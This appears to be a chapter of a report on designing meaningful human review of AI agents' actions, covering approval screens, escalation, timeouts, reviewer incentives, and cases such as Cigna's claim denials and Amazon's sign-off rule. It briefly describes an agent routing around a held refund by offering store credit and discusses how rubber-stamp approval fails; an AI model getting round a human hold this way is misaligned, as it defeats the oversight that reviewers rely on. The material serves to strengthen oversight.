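*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites a clearer failure. Three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. The designs failed most among people who enjoy effortful thinking less. Similarly, Buçinca and colleagues had found that their designs significantly improved the complete choice of both ingredients only for people who enjoy such thinking.

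These experiments give some support to making reviewers judge first, but none tested it on people approving an agent's actions. There is even less direct evidence for requiring reviewers to give reasons. A company that tries this should ask for reasons for approvals as well as refusals, because otherwise refusing will take more effort than approving. It should also ask for something specific, such as which record confirms the price, because a reviewer can type "looks fine" without reading anything.

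### When explanations help

Explanations sometimes worsen over-reliance, which means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which explanations led people to accept more recommendations, including incorrect ones. One reason may be that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and don't check its content. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, some people justified accepting a wrong answer by pointing out that the display included supporting evidence.

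*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people choose whether to engage with an explanation, and that explanations help in some situations. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary of five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. For example, a clerk can check the sentence "The damage qualifies under our refund policy" in a few seconds if the photograph and the relevant line of the policy are beside it, but can't check it quickly without them.

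Leaving gaps in an explanation to make people think may work less well than giving the full explanation. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which people relied on wrong answers less when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw the complete solution. A reviewer can judge first and still receive a full explanation afterwards.

The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues can't show whether explanations do harm, because every participant who had the AI's help also had access to an explanation. Eight per cent chose correctly, and the others may have been misled by the AI's suggestion alone. On an approval screen, the safest use of an explanation is to direct the reviewer to a record that could prove the agent wrong.

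### Two screens for the same refund

A customer of the online shop has ordered two lamps, and one has arrived broken. The agent proposes to refund the whole order. A poor approval screen might read:

> **Refund request**
>
> Lamp arrived broken. Policy allows a refund. Pay 180 euros?
>
> Approve / Reject

Every word of the summary is true, but the amount is wrong. The screen shows only the agent's figure, so the clerk would have to look elsewhere to discover the error.

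A better design begins with the records and hides the proposal:

> **Customer's message:** "My table lamp arrived with a cracked base. I'd like my money back."
>
> **Order, from the shop's database:** table lamp, 80 euros; floor lamp, 100 euros. Paid by card ending 4471.
>
> **Photograph, from the customer's message:** one lamp with a cracked base. Click to enlarge.
>
> **Earlier refunds:** none for this order; none to this delivery address in the past 90 days.
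>
> **How much should the shop refund?** Enter an amount to continue.

The clerk enters 80 euros, and the second part appears:

> **Agent's proposal:** refund 180 euros to card ending 4471. This is 100 euros more than your figure.
>
> **Agent's assumption:** both lamps were damaged.
>
> **Not found:** any message or photograph showing damage to the floor lamp.
>
> **If you approve:** the payment leaves at 18:00 today. Staff can cancel it until then. After that, the shop would have to ask the customer to return the money.

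The clerk now has a figure of their own to compare with the agent's and can see where the extra 100 euros came from. The prices come from the database, so the agent's mistake can't affect them. The line about earlier refunds would also show if several claims had come from one address.

This design takes longer because the clerk does much of the work of settling the claim. The shop would probably reserve it for refunds where a mistake would be expensive, and show the records and the proposal together for the rest. The extra work also keeps clerks in practice at the task they are supposed to check.

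## What the reviewer can do and where a case goes next

The clerk has entered 80 euros and the agent proposes 180. If the screen offers only "approve" and "reject", the clerk must either overpay by 100 euros or refuse a customer the shop owes 80 euros. After a rejection, the agent might propose the same sum again or tell the customer that the claim has failed. A clerk who expects either outcome has a reason to approve a proposal that is partly wrong.

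The simplest remedy is to let the clerk edit the action, changing 180 euros to 80. The agent must then use the new figure, or its next email may promise the customer 180 euros. AWS's *re:Invent 2025* describes a system in which a reviewer can correct a value before the agent's next step uses it, or replace the tool the agent chose.

Editing works when the reviewer knows the right answer. If the clerk can't tell whether the second lamp also broke, it makes more sense to hold the refund and ask for evidence, such as a photograph. The clerk could also approve part of the refund, paying 80 euros now and holding the other 100 until the customer replies.

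Sometimes the proposal suggests a wider fault. If the agent has refunded whole orders all morning when only one item was damaged, the clerk needs to pause the agent and undo the earlier refunds. The pause shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation, so Luo and Leon-Garcia have separate software hold the action until a person decides. Reid and colleagues list the authority to stop an agent or roll back its actions among their controls. If the clerk needs a manager's permission first, it may come too late to undo the agent's actions.

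Finally, the clerk can pass the case to someone with more authority or knowledge, which is called escalation.

### Two forms in Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for building applications on AI models, can give reviewers either a narrow or a wide set of options. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* demonstrates both with an assistant that books employees' time off.

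User confirmation is the narrow version. The agent pauses before an action, and the application shows the employee what it is about to do so they can confirm or reject it. The developer decides which actions need confirmation, so the agent can look up a leave balance without asking but must ask before booking anything.

In the wide version, return of control, the agent prepares the request and hands it to the application, which can display it as an editable form. In AWS's example, an employee asks for three days off but mistakenly starts them on a Sunday. The employee changes the date on the form, and the application, not the agent, submits the request. The developer has to build the form and the code that carries out the action. The setting applies to a whole group of actions.

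An edit can also introduce an error. The agent in the example checks the three days against a balance of five before it hands over control. If the employee then changes the three to 100, the agent does not check again, so the application itself has to refuse the request. The application also has to guard against typing errors, such as a clerk entering 800 instead of 80.

*Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, handles this by never letting a person's approval run an action directly. The system records the approval, then checks the action against its rules again. This also helps when circumstances change during the wait, for example because a colleague has already paid the refund. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) guards against changes to the action itself. It saves the exact action and its values when it asks for approval, and runs that saved version afterwards. A company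 needs both protections, since either the circumstances or the action can change before it runs.

Both Bedrock forms suit applications whose user is also the approver. They leave deadlines and escalation to the application. AWS recommends a separate workflow tool when reviewers have their own role.

### One case, step by step

Suppose that at 11:00 the shop's agent proposes to refund 900 euros to a card that wasn't used to pay for the order. The customer has written that the bank cancelled the original card. Refunds leave the shop's account at 18:00.

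The clerk who receives the case can't settle it, because only a fraud specialist may approve a payment to a new card. A case is escalated when the reviewer lacks the authority or knowledge to decide it, when the reviewer has a personal interest in the outcome, or when the deadline has passed.

Next, the case needs an owner. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises companies to name the person or role that owns each decision, because otherwise nobody can give an accountable verdict. Sending the case to a shared inbox doesn't give it an owner, since everyone who reads it can assume a colleague will answer. The shop could keep the clerk as owner until a specialist accepts the case.

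The specialist should receive the records the clerk saw, what the clerk has already checked, the remaining question and the shop's deadline for an answer. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) specifies a review package that nobody can change after the request is created. AWS advises storing the full context before notifying the reviewer, who can then open it on the same screen where they make the decision.

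Each person then needs a time limit. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) separately measures how long people take to acknowledge a case and to gain competent control of it. A specialist might accept the refund case in two minutes and need another hour to reach the customer by phone. The shop could allow 30 minutes to accept a case and another two hours to decide it. If the clerk escalates at 11:30 and the first specialist doesn't respond, the case goes to a second specialist at 12:00. That person must accept it by 12:30 and decide by 14:30, which leaves time for a manager to step in before 18:00.

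In the design of *Agent-First Tool API*, the agent can continue with other tasks while it waits for the reviewer's decision, and it receives the decision when it is made. But it should not try to get the same result another way, such as by offering the customer 900 euros in store credit. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* therefore also counts the actions an agent takes during the delay.

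When several requests are open, a system with a single slot for the "current request" can apply a person's answer to a request they never saw. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which compares the software that runs models as agents, warns of this problem. Giving each request its own identifier prevents it. If somebody stops the agent, its open requests should lapse so that a late "approve" has no effect.

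The last step is to return the outcome to the agent and its rules. An agent can learn little from a bare refusal, so *Agent-First Tool API* sends back the reviewer's reason. An approval should cover only the action that the specialist judged. AWS allows standing approvals for routine operations, but advises limiting each one to a specific command, pattern of values or resource and keeping it revocable. For higher-risk operations, it advises either excluding them from standing approvals or requiring people to renew their approval regularly. It is safe to record that "this customer may receive this refund on the new card", but a general rule that "refunds to new cards are fine" would remove review from the cases that most need it.

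Repeated decisions can justify a new rule. If clerks keep reducing refunds to the price of the damaged item, the shop can require the agent to name that item and take its price from the database. Someone should check a sample of those decisions first, because a rule based on careless decisions would keep repeating their errors.

### When time runs out

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes three policies for a request that nobody answers: refuse after a time limit, wait indefinitely, or wait indefinitely and send one reminder. Four of the five systems it tested wait without a limit. This avoids assuming an answer the person never gave, but work can stall for days. AWS considers an unlimited wait a mistake and recommends escalating to secondary reviewers or management, with a safe fallback, which is usually to block the action.

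A company could instead let the action proceed. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, H the loss if a wrong action goes ahead and D the cost of holding up a correct one. Proceeding costs pH on average and stopping costs (1 − p)D, so stopping is cheaper when

p > D / (H + D).

If a wrong refund loses the shop 900 euros and delaying a valid one costs it 20 euros in staff time and goodwill, stopping the refund is cheaper whenever the chance of error exceeds about 2.2 per cent. The chance is probably higher than that for a refund that a clerk has escalated. For a 15-euro refund with a delay cost of 5 euros, the threshold is 25 per cent, so the shop might reasonably pay the refund.

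The formula leaves out how people respond to the policy. If silence counts as approval, a fraudster can submit claims late on a Friday, and the busiest days will produce the most unreviewed payments.

Stopping can also do harm. An agent that has detected an intruder may ask to disconnect a server, and the intruder can keep copying data while the agent waits. An agent that stops halfway through replacing an order may have cancelled the old one without placing the new one. The company needs a specific fallback for such actions, such as a disconnection that staff can easily reverse. The company also needs to distinguish a hold from a refusal. If the agent treats a missed deadline as a refusal, it may tell a customer that the shop has rejected a valid claim.

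### Making time for a decision

Deadlines matter less if the company splits an action into a step that people can reverse and a later step that is final. An agent can save an email as a draft for someone to send, or schedule it to go out in 30 minutes unless someone cancels it. It can show a price change to 1 per cent of visitors for an hour before everyone sees it. It can move files to a holding area for 30 days instead of deleting them, provided it has no permission to empty that area.

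Drafts stay unsent until someone reviews them, so they form another approval queue. A delayed email goes out even if nobody looks at it, so the delay helps only if a person or an automatic check examines the email in time. If the shop usually discovers wrong refunds in its monthly accounts, holding payments until 18:00 will by itself prevent few of them.

These methods have other drawbacks. Urgent messages arrive late, the first visitors may still see a wrong price, and a customer who asked the shop to erase personal data may not want it kept for another month. But when reviewers can't keep up, a recoverable deletion limits damage more than an approval prompt that someone accepts without reading.

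### Stepping in instead of approving

If people can undo most of what an agent does, they may not need to approve each action in advance. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, found that Claude Code's users moved in this direction with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval, meaning without any manual approval, in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

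Anthropic concludes that effective oversight requires that reviewers can intervene when it matters, but not that they approve every action. It argues that rules requiring such approval would add friction without necessarily making agents safer.

The agent's own pauses also give people a chance to intervene. Claude sorted the reasons for 500,000 pauses and 500,000 interruptions, and these were the most common:

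| Why Claude Code stopped itself | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
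| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | They had changed the requirements | 5% |

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not have been asking at the right moments.

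Going by the table, people seem to interrupt mostly to steer the work. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but the table has no separate category for stopping a dangerous action. The study doesn't report how many turns ought to have been interrupted, so the rise in interruptions from 5 to 9 per cent doesn't show that the catch rate rose. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, as Anthropic notes, and people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. The figures also don't show whether the interruptions came in the sessions with full auto-approval.

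Intervention can prevent harm only if somebody notices the problem while there is still time to act. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and a command that deletes a database may take one second. By early January, about one turn in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen that long. Anthropic cautions that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and compare it before release.

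How much this matters depends on how many actions are final. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude judged each call on its own and could not always tell real actions from simulated ones. Waghmare and Sufi provisionally labelled 21 per cent of agent tools irreversible, but they counted the tools available, not how often agents used them, and their definition may differ.

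Intervention can reasonably replace approval for actions that somebody can undo and is likely to notice in time. Dropping prompts that people approve unread loses little protection, and most of the testers in Anthropic's later study approved a dangerous command that way. For irreversible actions that could do serious harm, intervention would come too late, so the company still needs someone to decide beforehand. If 0.8 per cent of tool calls are irreversible, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would take about eight such actions, which one person could review properly.

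### Does a second reviewer help?

For its most serious decisions, a company may want two people to agree. Cymek (2024) calculates in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* that if each catches 70 per cent of errors and their misses are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.3² = 91 per cent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, the formula for errors shared by two AI models gives about 85 per cent. Two of the Claude Code testers, with their catch rate of 13.6 per cent, would still have caught only about 25 per cent if they had checked each command independently.

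Hospitals have long applied this idea by having two nurses check a medicine before a patient receives it. *Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) found too little evidence to support or refute the practice. A later review of 13 studies, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), reached a similar conclusion. Of its three good studies, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link and one measured only whether nurses followed the policy. An older study, described in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two checkers and 2.98 with one, a difference the researchers thought might not matter clinically.

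One reason for the weak results may be that the second check is rarely independent. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses, but 36 of them (1 per cent) received an independent one. In 92.5 per cent, one nurse shared information that could influence the other, which researchers call a primed check. Among the doses that required it, double-checking had no significant association with errors (odds ratio 0.89, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Each check took 6.4 minutes on average.

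Where double-checking was optional, nurses did it for 26 per cent of doses, and those doses had fewer errors (odds ratio 0.71). Perhaps nurses pay more attention to a check they have chosen to make, or perhaps the nurses who choose to check are more careful anyway. The study can't separate these explanations, and it included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independence reduces errors. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*, a response to the 2019 review, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient safety organisation, urges hospitals to keep using independent checks but to choose carefully when to use them.

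Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies. Ten examined what affects whether nurses double-check, and the other four examined ways to get them to double-check more often. The obstacles include interruptions, time pressure and the lack of a free colleague. Zhao, Liu and colleagues also note that two checkers may each leave responsibility to the other, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague. They recommend requiring double-checks only in higher-risk situations and giving staff the time to do them.

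In laboratory experiments, people who shared the job of monitoring an automated system relied on each other when they expected only their team's result to count. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), they individually found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, so a pair did no better than one person. When participants expected individual feedback, they worked about as hard as people working alone, and pairs did better.

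In Cymek's 2024 experiments, pairs of people searched images for rare targets, one person after the other. When neither could see the other's marks, pairs found 71 per cent of the targets, while people working alone found 40 per cent. In a second experiment, the second person saw marks that supposedly came from the first, and spent 7.0 seconds per image to the first person's 8.9. Pairs still beat individuals by a similar margin, so seeing a colleague's answer doesn't always cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. However, the researchers had scripted the marks, and they compared detection only in the final part, when the second person saw no marks.

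People may also rely on a machine that has checked first. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students inspect images of circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had marked nearly all the defects. The students who followed the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five defects it missed, while those working alone found 4.2 of the same five. Both groups looked over almost all of each board, so the students who followed the robot probably looked less attentively. A clerk may likewise look less carefully at a refund if they know an automatic check has already passed it.

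Two checks are close to independent when each person works from the original records, decides before seeing the other's decision and answers for it individually. In the 900-euro case, the specialist should review the clerk's evidence and record a decision before seeing the clerk's opinion. This takes longer than asking "I think this is fine, do you agree?", so the shop would reserve it for large or irreversible payments. If the two disagree, the payment stays on hold while a third person decides. Two people who never confer can still make the same mistake if both rely on the same forged bank letter, so one of them should confirm the new card with the customer through the contact details already on file.

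## Why organisations let review become decorative

Even if a company gives its reviewers a short queue, good evidence and a working refuse button, review can still be decorative if the reviewers lose more than they gain by checking carefully. The company may also have its own reasons to leave review that way.

### What a careful check is worth to the reviewer

Suppose the shop has a second agent that pays suppliers' invoices, and an accounts clerk approves each payment. Let p be the chance that a payment is wrong and d the chance that a careful check finds the fault. B is what the clerk personally loses by approving a bad payment, such as a bonus or a manager's good opinion, allowing for the chance that nobody traces the mistake. The cost of the check to the clerk, c, includes the effort and the risk of missing a target for payments cleared. Checking pays for the clerk only if

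p × d × B > c.

As an illustration with invented numbers, take p = 0.01, d = 0.7, B = 500 euros and c = 5 euros. A careful check then gains the clerk 0.01 × 0.7 × 500 = 3.50 euros on average and costs 5 euros, so clicking through is rational. If a bad payment costs the company 20,000 euros, the company gains 140 euros from the same check. Over 1,000 payments, the average results are:

| | Clerk approves everything unread | Clerk checks every payment |
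| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad payments that go out | 10 | 3 |
| Clerk's loss from bad payments | 5,000 euros | 1,500 euros |
| Clerk's cost of checking | 0 | 5,000 euros |
| Clerk's total cost | 5,000 euros | 6,500 euros |
| Company's loss from bad payments | 200,000 euros | 60,000 euros |

The clerk is 1,500 euros better off by not reading, and the company is 140,000 euros worse off.

Refusing a payment may also mean that the clerk has to fill in a form or argue with the team that wants the supplier paid. If each refusal is as bad for the clerk as losing f, the average gain from a check falls to p × d × (B − f). With f = 200 euros, the gain is 2.10 euros instead of 3.50. A clerk who expects an argument over every refusal therefore has less reason to look for faults.

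A better agent further weakens the clerk's incentive to check. With the numbers above, checking is worthwhile once B exceeds about 714 euros. If errors become half as common, B has to exceed about 1,430 euros. The company could threaten a harsher penalty, but that helps only if checking finds faults. If the screen shows so little that a careful check finds only one fault in ten, B has to exceed 5,000 euros, and most of the penalties would be for errors the clerk could not have found.

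Real reviewers don't calculate like this, and one with fitting intentions may check carefully even when the effort outweighs the benefit to them. In the marking workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants wanted to feel that they were contributing something meaningful and to exchange views with other reviewers. The researchers connect this to psychological research that found people are more motivated when their work gives them autonomy, a sense of competence and contact with others. A clerk who presses "approve" all day gets little of these, so each check feels like more effort. If the shop also ranks its clerks by payments cleared, the conscientious ones will look slow.

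### What the company gains from a weak check

In the illustration, the company could easily afford to make checking worthwhile for the clerk, but its managers may never see the 140 euros. A daily report shows how many payments were cleared, while a loss that the clerk prevented may not be recorded anywhere. A manager who sets a target for payments cleared makes it harder for the clerk to spend time checking, and sees only that the queue moves faster.

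The savings that justified the agent may rule out careful review. If the agent proposes 400 payments a day and a careful check takes ten minutes, checking them all takes about 67 hours of work a day, which requires more than eight full-time clerks. A manager who promised that one clerk would be enough can keep that promise only if the clerk skims or if most payments skip human review.

Reporting lines can also discourage reviewers from refusing an agent's output. If the clerk works for the head of the purchasing team that runs the agent, each refusal delays that team's work and annoys the person who writes the clerk's appraisal. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who oversees an agent should not benefit from having its output approved, because that benefit could create "a structural incentive against intervention".

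A decorative reviewer can be useful to the company as someone to blame. Elish points out that a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver. If customers and regulators blame the clerk for a 20,000-euro mistake, the managers who bought the agent and set the clerk's targets suffer less from it, so they have less reason to pay for a real check.

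In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), the policy scholar Ben Wagner describes "quasi-automation", in which people act as a rubber stamp in an otherwise automatic process. His cases are self-driving cars, border searches based on airline passenger records, and social media moderation. Wagner argues that rules tend to assign a decision either to a person or to a machine, so adding a person can take the decision outside the rules for automated decisions while leaving that person liable for something they barely control. Elish is mainly concerned with whom people blame after a failure, and Wagner's argument adds a reason for a company to add a reviewer in the first place.

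Neither account shows how often companies do this deliberately. Review can also become decorative without anyone planning it, if one manager sets a target, another cuts the staff and nobody measures how many errors the remaining reviewers catch.

### Cigna's claim reviews

A well-documented case from health insurance doesn't involve an AI agent. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described how the American insurer Cigna rejected some medical claims. Cigna's system, called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), compared each test or treatment with a list of diagnoses Cigna accepted as grounds for it. When the two didn't match, the system passed the claim to a company doctor to sign the denial. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

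Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica. At that speed, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each would take 25,000 hours, the work of nearly 80 doctors full time for two months.

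The documents also suggest why Cigna did not pay for those hours. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor reviewing the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. For cheaper tests, it had been simpler to pay the bill. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test of the nervous system to the PxDx list and estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about 2.4 million dollars. That is about 135 dollars per denied claim, less than the ordinary process would have cost, so the denials were profitable only if the doctor spent almost no time on them.

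Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard that showed how many PxDx cases each had handled. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. ProPublica doesn't report that pay depended on the scorecard, but a wrong denial was unlikely to come back to the doctor who signed it, since Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Van Terheyden won only when an outside doctor read his medical record, seven months after the test.

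In the invoice example, the company loses money when its clerk misses an error. When a Cigna doctor wrongly denied a claim, the patient paid, and Cigna or its client kept the money. Giving the doctors the same incentives as Cigna would therefore not have made them more careful.

Cigna disputes this account. It called the reporting "biased and incomplete", said the system was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and rejected the description of doctors denying claims without examining them. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a later statement in which the company said that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm" and that most patients pay nothing extra even when it denies a claim. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that it let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had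 a right to deny, and that everyone gains when insurers don't pay for unnecessary care. That may justify the list, but it doesn't explain what the doctor's signature added.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a federal court in California found that Cigna had not used PxDx to review the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs. Cigna had produced evidence of this, and those three plaintiffs had produced none against it. Courthouse News reported that the judge, Dale Drozd, also dismissed the legal claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms entitling them to the money.

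The other plaintiffs could pursue their claim that Cigna had breached its duty to them. Their plans said that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors' control over PxDx satisfied this. Judge Drozd disagreed. According to Hilton, he wrote that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan. At that stage, the court had to assume that the plaintiffs' main allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish how Cigna's doctors worked. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims had broken federal benefits law.

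In August 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence. Their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) mentions nearly 2.1 million pages of documents from Cigna and a similar lawsuit in Connecticut. They asked the court to set a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to apply to represent a wider class of patients, with arguments on that question continuing until March 2027. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027.

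### Amazon's reported sign-off rule

In March 2026, after several outages on its shopping site, Amazon reportedly added human review. The Financial Times obtained an internal email and reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it.

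Amazon denies the report that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

NDTV, citing documents seen by Business Insider, describes a different rule. For 90 days, engineers had to get two people to review any change to about 335 of the most important systems, and had to document the change first. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, called this "controlled friction". The rule covered all changes to these systems, whether or not they involved AI tools, so NDTV's account and Amazon's denial could both be accurate. The rule for junior engineers remains disputed.

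If a company did adopt such a rule, its senior engineers would probably know enough to judge the changes but might not have the time. Suppose ten engineers each submit four AI-assisted changes a day and a proper review takes 20 minutes. One senior engineer would need more than 13 hours a day to review them all. Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October, according to Roytburg, though that doesn't show that its reviewers were short of time.

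Extra approval might not have prevented the reported failures. According to documents that NDTV describes, an outage on 5 March that led to 6.3 million lost orders followed a change deployed without going through the formal approval process. An extra approver can't catch a change that skips approval, but deployment software that rejects unapproved changes can stop it. A review of AI-written code could also miss a mistake that began with bad advice to an engineer.

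The case also involves a dispute over blame. Amazon attributes the incident involving the AI tool to "user error", but adds that its own systems let the error have a broader impact than it should have, which puts some of the responsibility on their design. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) describes an earlier dispute, in which the Financial Times linked outages at Amazon Web Services to the company's coding agent Kiro and Amazon blamed people instead. Whether those people were in a moral crumple zone depends on how much control they had over the agent and what it had shown them.

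### Feeling responsible

A reviewer's personal stake, B, includes the discomfort of feeling responsible for a bad outcome, and the design of the review step can change how responsible the reviewer feels. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, people who could only accept or reject a single action felt less responsible for a crash than people with two or more options.

The participants, recruited online, watched 40-second flight videos. In each video, an alarm signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later the video stopped, and participants had seven seconds to choose an action. The screen greyed out any actions that the simulated AI had ruled out as unsafe. After the last flight, participants used seven-point scales to rate how responsible they, the AI and its developer were.

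The group with one action left also decided faster than the others. Its members felt less responsible themselves but did not hold the developer more responsible. The findings on the AI's responsibility are less clear, because the abstract reports no change but the detailed results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions. The researchers didn't ask about the reviewer's employer, which usually designs the review step.

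The groups with two, four and six actions didn't differ significantly in accuracy or in how responsible they felt. That suggests a company can remove bad options without making reviewers feel less responsible, as long as a real choice remains. However, the participants were not experts, nothing real was at stake, and they rated their responsibility only once, after a crash they could not have prevented. The experiment also didn't test whether people who feel less responsible check less carefully. The one-action group decided faster, but perhaps only because one option takes less time to consider than two.

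Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to give reviewers pseudo-options instead of a real choice. If that worked, the clerk would feel responsible for a payment they still couldn't stop. A company should therefore not treat a reviewer's sense of responsibility as evidence of control.

### Incentives, competence and influence

Banks faced a similar problem with the mathematical models they use to price loans and estimate losses. The people who build a model want it used, and a colleague who signs it off may have little reason to object. In *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to subject models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who could identify a model's limitations and get it changed.

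The guidance described effective challenge as depending on incentives, competence and influence. Incentives are stronger when the challengers are separate from the developers and when pay and company culture support them. Competence means the technical knowledge to criticise the model. Influence comes from formal authority, standing in the organisation and the support of senior managers. A clerk with a working refuse button could still lack influence if the head of purchasing reversed every refusal and nobody more senior objected.

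ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had medical training and the formal authority to decide, but they worked without patient files and were scored on how many cases they handled. Under the sign-off rule that Amazon reportedly introduced, senior engineers would have had the competence and standing to review, but their incentives would have depended on whether reviewing counted as part of their job or took time away from it.

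The supervisors wrote the guidance for experts who examine a bank's models in depth, not for clerks who approve hundreds of payments, and it never applied to an online shop. The shop can still use the guidance's three headings to find out why its reviewers almost never refuse anything.

### Making careful review worthwhile

**Separate reporting lines** make it less risky for a reviewer to refuse approval. The shop could have the accounts clerk report to the head of finance, whose results don't depend on how fast purchasing pays its suppliers. But someone outside the team may know less about its work, so Mitchell and colleagues want companies to choose overseers with enough expertise to judge the output and to keep them separate from those who benefit from its approval. A company too small for a separate review team could have two teams check each other's agents, though they might be lenient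 with each other.

**Protected time** reduces the cost of checking. If dropping the target for payments cleared cut c from 5 to 3 euros, checking would be worthwhile for the clerk in the illustration without any increase in penalties. The company then has to base the number of cases it sends for review on the time available. Two clerks with 15 working hours a day between them can check 90 payments at ten minutes each. If the agent proposes 400 a day, the company has to route the other 310 elsewhere, hire more clerks or slow the agent down.

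**Credit for justified refusals** gives the clerk something to gain from checking. If the company paid the clerk 300 euros for each bad payment stopped, the average gain from a check would rise to 0.01 × 0.7 × 800 = 5.60 euros, just above its cost. Over 1,000 payments, the company would pay about 2,100 euros in rewards and avoid losses of 140,000 euros. Seeded errors can strengthen the incentive by giving the clerk more faults to find.

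Someone other than the clerk has to decide which refusals were justified. If the shop rewarded every refusal, clerks would refuse good payments and suppliers would wait for their money. If it rewarded only refusals that turned out to be right, clerks might let doubtful payments through, so a refusal with a sensible documented reason should be rewarded even if the payment proves valid. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rewarding high-quality oversight and dropping productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. But they warn that collecting data to monitor reviewers is workplace surveillance, that a company could reuse the data in performance evaluations, and that people may start trying to score well on the measure instead of doing the job well. A large cash reward would make people more likely to do this than praise or a good appraisal.

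**Blaming whoever had the authority to prevent a failure** gives managers a reason to pay for all this. The organisation can write down in advance who answers for which kind of failure. The clerk answers for approving a payment if the wrong account number was plainly visible and there was time to read it. The manager who set the target answers if it left the clerk only 40 seconds per payment, and whoever designed the screen answers if it didn't show the account number. After a bad payment, the investigation should begin with what the clerk could see and do at the time, and how many other cases were waiting.

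Mitchell and colleagues base their proposals for role separation and better incentives on research on oversight and automation. They did not test the proposals in a trial with people who review agents. The arithmetic can help a company choose which changes to try, but the company would still have to test whether they raise its own reviewers' catch rate.

All these remedies assume that the company loses when a reviewer misses an error. When the loss falls on customers who rarely complain, as with Cigna's patients, better incentives inside the company may not help, because managers have little reason to introduce them. Pressure then has to come from outside, for example through an easy appeal to someone the company doesn't employ, or from a court or regulator that asks what the reviewer actually did.

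## What the law counts as meaningful human review

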